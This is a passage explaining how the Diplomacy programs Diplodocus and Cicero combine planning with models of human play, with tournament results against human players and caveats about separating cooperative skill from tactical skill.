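| 0.01 | 0.02% | 99.98% |

As the penalty increases, the program moves from nearly pure calculation to nearly human play. If two actions are equally good, the program keeps the human preference between them whatever the penalty. This preserves conventions, because the ordinary payoff often gives no reason to prefer one convention to another.

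People differ in how carefully they calculate, so Diplodocus draws λ at random for each player when predicting everyone's moves. It then uses a low λ to choose its own move, which lets it depart further from human habits while still predicting that the others will play much like people.

Bakhtin and colleagues tested two versions in a 200-game tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had one program and six people, all anonymous, and the two versions shared the 200 games with other programs. The two versions had the highest average scores of the 48 participants who played more than two games, and ranked first and third by Elo rating. Because the players were anonymous, people could not easily study the program's habits or join forces against it.

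The need for human conventions is clearest in full Diplomacy, which adds private negotiation, because a program trained from scratch would almost certainly not invent English. Meta's Cicero, introduced in *Science* in 2022, combined similar planning with a language model trained on messages from human games. In 40 anonymous online games, it scored more than twice the average of the human players and ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game.

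Neither program's results show how much of its score came from skill at cooperation and how much from skill at tactics. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about Dota 2, where mixed teams of people and programs may have won because the programs were good individually. But tactical skill alone was not enough for DORA, which was superhuman against one opponent but did poorly among six players with human habits.
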